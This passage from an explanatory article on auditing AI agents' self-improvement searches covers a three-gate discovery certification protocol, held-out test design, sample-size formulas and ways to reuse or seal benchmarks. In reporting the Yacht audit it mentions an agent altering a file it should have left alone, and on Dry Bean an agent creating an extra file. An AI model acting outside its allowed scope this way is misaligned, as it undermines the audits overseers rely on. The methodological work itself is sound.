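Four changes survived, and Liu and colleagues combined them into a new harness. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in the search, it cut the cost of running EdgeBench from $1,339 to $894. About the same proportional saving carried over to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the search. The average score fell by about 6% with both models, from roughly 45 to 42. On 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4, the new harness cost 26% less to run than the original but solved 15 tasks instead of 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

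Two details weaken the held-out evidence. Liu and colleagues used 11 of EdgeBench's 51 public tasks to accept or reject frozen candidates and reserved the other 40 for the final evaluation, but their published averages cover all 51. They also report a "Performance" version, which for each model is the single change that scored highest on EdgeBench. Selection bias has probably inflated its gains of 5.3% and 12.8%, because each is the best of several test scores. The combined harness's cost savings don't have this selection bias.

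### The three gates of the Discovery Certification Protocol

A test like this can show that a method works, but not whether the agent needed its experiments to find the method. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separate these two questions with their Discovery Certification Protocol, which consists of three tests called gates. Before the run, the researchers register the model, its budget, its starting information and every threshold.

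Gate 1 tests whether the gain is large enough to be useful. Write A* for the frozen candidate, b for the baseline and μ for average performance on the sealed test population. Then the candidate passes if

LCB[ μ(A*) − μ(b) ] ≥ δ_min

where LCB is the lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range of gains compatible with the data, and δ_min is the smallest useful gain. If δ_min is 1 point, a measured gain of 3 points passes when its range is 1.6 to 4.4 and does not pass when its range is 0.5 to 5.5.

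Gate 2 tests whether other agents can match the result without doing the research. A fresh agent gets the same model, tools, budget and starting information as the original one, along with every web page that the original agent saw. It gets neither the history of the original run nor any new measurements. The reproducers in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues received a short description of the winning strategy, but these agents receive no hint of it. Any valid method counts as a match if

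score ≥ x − ε

where x is the original result and ε is a small tolerance. A single match refutes the claim that the result depended on the research run.

If no agent succeeds, the auditor can calculate how likely a success could still be. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance p of matching the result. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to a chosen error level α:

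(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 96 attempts and an error level of 1%, this gives 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468. The auditor can say with 99% confidence that a fresh attempt under these conditions succeeds less than 4.7% of the time. Ning and colleagues require a bound of at most 5%, so 90 failures would have been enough.

The bound doesn't rule out a rare route to the result. If one attempt in 100 would succeed, there is still a 38% chance that all 96 attempts fail. The bound is also on the success rate of a single attempt, so at a rate of 4.7%, a team that tried 15 times would have about an even chance of at least one match. And it applies only to the registered model, so a newer one might match the result easily.

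Gate 3 tests whether the experimental results helped the agent. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point in the run. One agent in each pair receives the true results of its experiments, and the other receives neutral messages that contain no measurements. The effect of feedback is

Δ = average result with true feedback − average result with neutral messages

The lower confidence bound on Δ must exceed a registered minimum plus a safety margin. The wording of a neutral message might itself affect an agent, so the researchers also compare two kinds of neutral message on tasks that agents can solve from the starting information. The two kinds must produce nearly equal results.

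Only gate 1 tests generalisation, and only as far as the sealed test represents the cases in the claim. Gates 2 and 3 concern discovery. In one of Ning and colleagues' development cases, an agent worked on the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit within given limits. It raised the score from 0.914 to 0.935, twice the gain required. The improvement was real, but the discovery claim failed because a fresh agent with no access to the run history reached 0.936. The gates also don't test whether somebody had already published the method, which Ning and colleagues leave to a separate assessment.

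### The Yacht and Ionosphere audits

Ning and colleagues ran all three gates on two public datasets, Yacht (measurements of hulls and speeds) and Ionosphere (radar signals). For each dataset, they defined 16 versions of a data-analysis program by turning four options on or off. The agent started with the performance of two versions, could measure eight more, and had to predict the other six. Its score depended on how accurately the completed table of 16 results showed the effect of switching each option.

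| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: two known values, their average elsewhere | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| Eight measurements added, no predictions | 0.299 | 0.426 |
| The agent's completed table | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score needed to match it | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best of 96 fresh attempts (gate 2) | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Matches with true feedback (gate 3) | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Matches with neutral messages (gate 3) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
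| 99% confidence interval for the feedback effect | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.78 |

Both results passed the first two gates. However, gate 1 required a gain of only 0.20, and the evaluator's automatic copying of the eight measurements into the table was enough to pass it before the agent had predicted anything. The agent's predictions then added 0.47 on Yacht and 0.23 on Ionosphere, which is better evidence that it had learned something from the measurements.

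The gate 2 result, zero matches in 96 attempts, is also weak evidence that the original agent had an unusual insight. The fresh agents had two measured values while the original agent had ten, and they were not allowed to measure more. Their failure shows that the task required data. Ning and colleagues did run 45 control sessions on each dataset to check the set-up, and all of them succeeded. But in those sessions an agent only had to copy a marker from a file and finish, so they show that agents could read and write files, not that they could do the task.

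Gate 3 was inconclusive for both datasets because the lower confidence bound had to be at least 0.30, and neither came close. On Yacht, one agent also altered a file it should have left alone, which made the comparison of neutral messages incomplete. On Ionosphere, that comparison was complete but not precise enough. The intervals are cautious, since nine matches against none would be significant in an ordinary paired test. True feedback therefore probably helped on Yacht, but the audit could not show that it helped as much as the registered minimum.

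The matches with true feedback also show how repeatable the original results were. Only 9 of 30 agents came within the tolerance on Yacht, although they could make the same number of measurements. The audited run's score of 0.768 is therefore better than this agent usually achieves.

Ning and colleagues collected the records and ran the checks behind these passes themselves, and they state that they have issued no formal certificate. A certificate would require an independent authority to approve the plan in advance, hold the sealed test and countersign the records. A third dataset, Dry Bean, shows why independence matters. An agent had created an extra file, which made the audit incomplete under the original rule. The researchers relaxed that rule after scoring gate 2, and the verdict changed from inconclusive to pass. They published both verdicts and called the second one exploratory, but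 a less careful team could have published only the pass.

### One audit from claim to verdict

Suppose a company wants an agent to improve its ticket classifier. Before the search, the operator registers the claim that the new classifier will be at least 1 percentage point more accurate than the tuned old one on next month's tickets. A smaller gain would not justify switching. The agent may run 100 trials, and the candidate with the best validation score will go forward.

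The operator must also decide how many tickets to test on. Both classifiers will label the same tickets, so only the tickets that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. Let d be the share of such tickets and g the true gain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items, which for this case becomes

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

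The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of tickets and the true gain is 3 points, N is 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 870. With only two labels, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the operator can estimate d from unlabelled tickets.

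Testing each classifier on separate tickets would take about 3,550 tickets per classifier. Testing the classifiers on the same 200 tickets would detect a 3-point gain only about 27% of the time.

But 870 tickets are enough only to show that the gain is above zero. To show that a true gain of 3 points is above 1 point, the test has to detect a 2-point difference. The g² in the denominator becomes 0.02², which raises N to about 1,945. With 870 tickets, the candidate would pass only 47% of the time. The operator registers 2,000 tickets, each from a different customer so that they are close to independent.

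The search ends with a candidate that is 3 points better than the old classifier on the validation set. The operator freezes it and opens the test only after an outside auditor has looked for leakage. The candidate passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 1 point, and fails if the whole interval is below 1 point. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The table shows five ways this could end.

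| Leakage audit | Only new classifier right | Only old classifier right | Gain and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 130 | 70 | 3.0 points (1.6 to 4.4) | Pass |
| Clean | 115 | 85 | 1.5 points (0.1 to 2.9) | Inconclusive |
| Clean | 94 | 106 | −0.6 points (−2.0 to 0.8) | Fail |
| Candidate uses a field that staff fill in after closing the ticket | Test not opened | Test not opened | None | Fail |
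| Logs of 12 trials are missing | Test not opened | Test not opened | None | Inconclusive |

In the second row, the new classifier is significantly better than the old one by the usual standard, since the interval excludes zero. But it neither passes nor fails, because the true gain may be too small to be useful or could be nearly 3 points. The company can collect more tickets and register another audit, but it should not keep adding tickets to this one until the whole interval is above 1 point, unless the plan included a method for repeated looks at the data.

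Many published comparisons would be inconclusive by this standard. Kotawala examined neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. In four of the nine pairs, the benchmark was too small to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

A faulty audit can also produce a convincing number. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks, in which they altered questions and measured how much the models' scores changed. On two of the benchmarks, one kind of alteration never reached the model because the scoring program built its prompts from fields they had not altered. The scores therefore appeared perfectly stable. While fixing this, they introduced another bug that set some of the measured changes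 to exactly zero. They found it only by inspecting the raw outputs.

They then sorted ten combinations of model and benchmark by how far the evidence could be trusted. They confirmed none, and could not have, because two of their six checks were not yet in place. Withholding a verdict was still better than reporting the numbers as if the checks had passed.

### Can anyone trust a test they cannot see?

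One objection to sealed tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes, which are common even in prominent tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a review of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which are public. The reviewers verified 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and remained uncertain about 689. Models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version.

The organisation that holds a secret test may also have a conflict of interest. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models on private tests. They simulated two such companies, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. Each trained a copy of the same small model on its own answers, then judged both copies. Claude preferred the Claude-trained copy in 61% of comparisons,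 while GPT-4o preferred it in 49%. Human experts may be more or less biased, but the simulation shows that a test can favour some models even if no question leaks.

A common argument is that a test only has to stay secret until scoring is over. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an annual event modelled on school olympiads. Organisers would seal the tasks and publish a hash of the encrypted files, and developers would submit frozen models. After scoring every model with the same program, the organisers would release the tasks, code and logs. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the released tasks were the ones sealed. If anyone found an error in the scoring code, the organisers would fix it and rescore every model. Nobody has yet held such an event, and Cruz and Aji concede that it would need trusted organisers and that some tasks might still resemble the models' training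 data.

Secure hardware may help when the test data can never be released, for example because they are medical records. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs the test inside a protected part of a processor, so that the developer can't read the test data and the auditor can't copy the model. The hardware issues a signed record of which model and audit code ran. This record would prove that the approved test took place, but not that its questions were good.

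### What happens when fresh tests run out?

A test no longer works as a held-out test once someone has released it or used its results to guide a search. Some organisations can easily replace it. For example, a company may receive new support tickets every month, and these make a better test than old ones because no model can have seen them.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a similar approach to forecasting. The researcher assembled the test data, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended, so the agent's workspace never contained it. This protects less well than waiting for new data, because the events had already happened and, as the paper notes, an agent with internet access could have downloaded the figures.

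Where fresh data are scarce, an operator can reuse one test set if the search learns very little from it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE, which returns only the decision on which candidate, if any, to accept. As with the Ladder and the one-bit experiments, the limited feedback allows only so many possible histories. REUSE divides a single error allowance among all the comparisons that could arise in any of them. With K candidates per round, the allowance for one comparison in round t, after p earlier acceptances, is

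δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where α is the total error level. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is about √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n) for n items, so it grows as the allowance shrinks. With 10,000 items, 10% disagreement, eight candidates per round and a 5% error level, the test can detect a gain of about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 200, after five acceptances, it needs about 3.2 points. The test set doesn't run out, but it gradually stops being able to confirm small improvements.

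Sun and colleagues tried this on a forest-classification task with 200 rounds of search. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements when measured on 50,000 further examples. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final systems scored within 0.04 points of the best competing method. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one task, and the search used a small language model that could change only a few components at a time.

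### Is it worth auditing a cheap search?

Audits can cost far more than the search. Ning and colleagues spent $33 to $61 on each of their four main audits, while the runs they audited cost between $0.23 and $0.35. Most of the money went on the fresh attempts and paired runs of gates 2 and 3, which matter only if the producer claims a discovery. A company that just wants a better classifier can stop after the leakage audit and gate 1. An auditor testing for discovery can stop at the first match, because one match refutes the claim.

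These audits were affordable because each run was cheap. Anthropic's April search cost about $18,000, and giving 96 fresh teams of agents the same budget would cost up to $1.7 million. For searches of that size, auditors would have to accept fewer attempts and a weaker bound on the success rate. If ten attempts all failed, auditors could conclude only that the success rate is below 37%, at the same error level.

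Operators can also spend less on scoring. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed BranchCert, which compares several candidates with the current program on tasks in a random order and stops once there is enough evidence. It returns one of three verdicts: accept a named candidate, none is better, or undecided. In six recorded search loops, BranchCert reached a verdict in every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores, and none of the verdicts was wrong. Each verdict applies only to the fixed set of tasks being scored, so BranchCert saves money during the search but doesn't replace the held-out test.

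### What stops a team from repeating audits until one passes?

In the ticket example, a classifier whose true gain is exactly 1 point has a 2.5% chance of passing with an interval entirely above 1 point. If a team audits 20 such classifiers separately, the chance that at least one passes this way is 40%, and the team could report only the passes. Selective reporting of this kind happens on public rankings. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing one.

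The same thing happens inside a search loop that keeps whatever scores higher, which *PACE* (2026) describes as a series of "unregistered, uncorrected significance tests". The textbook correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, but in an open-ended search nobody knows that number in advance.

An operator can instead set a total error allowance and give each new audit a smaller share of it, as REUSE does for rounds of search. If the shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, they never add up to more than one, however many audits the team starts. With a total allowance of 2.5%, the first audit would have an error level of 1.25%, the second about 0.42% and the third about 0.21%. A team could still try again after a failure, but it would need stronger evidence each time.

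Ning and colleagues similarly count every started audit against the allowance, even if it fails or never finishes. Otherwise, a team could abandon an audit that was going badly and not count it.

The rule works only if outsiders know how many audits began. A producer that keeps the only list of its audits can leave out the failures, so someone else has to record each audit before it starts. Medicine addressed the same problem with public registries. The largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, lists more than half a million studies.
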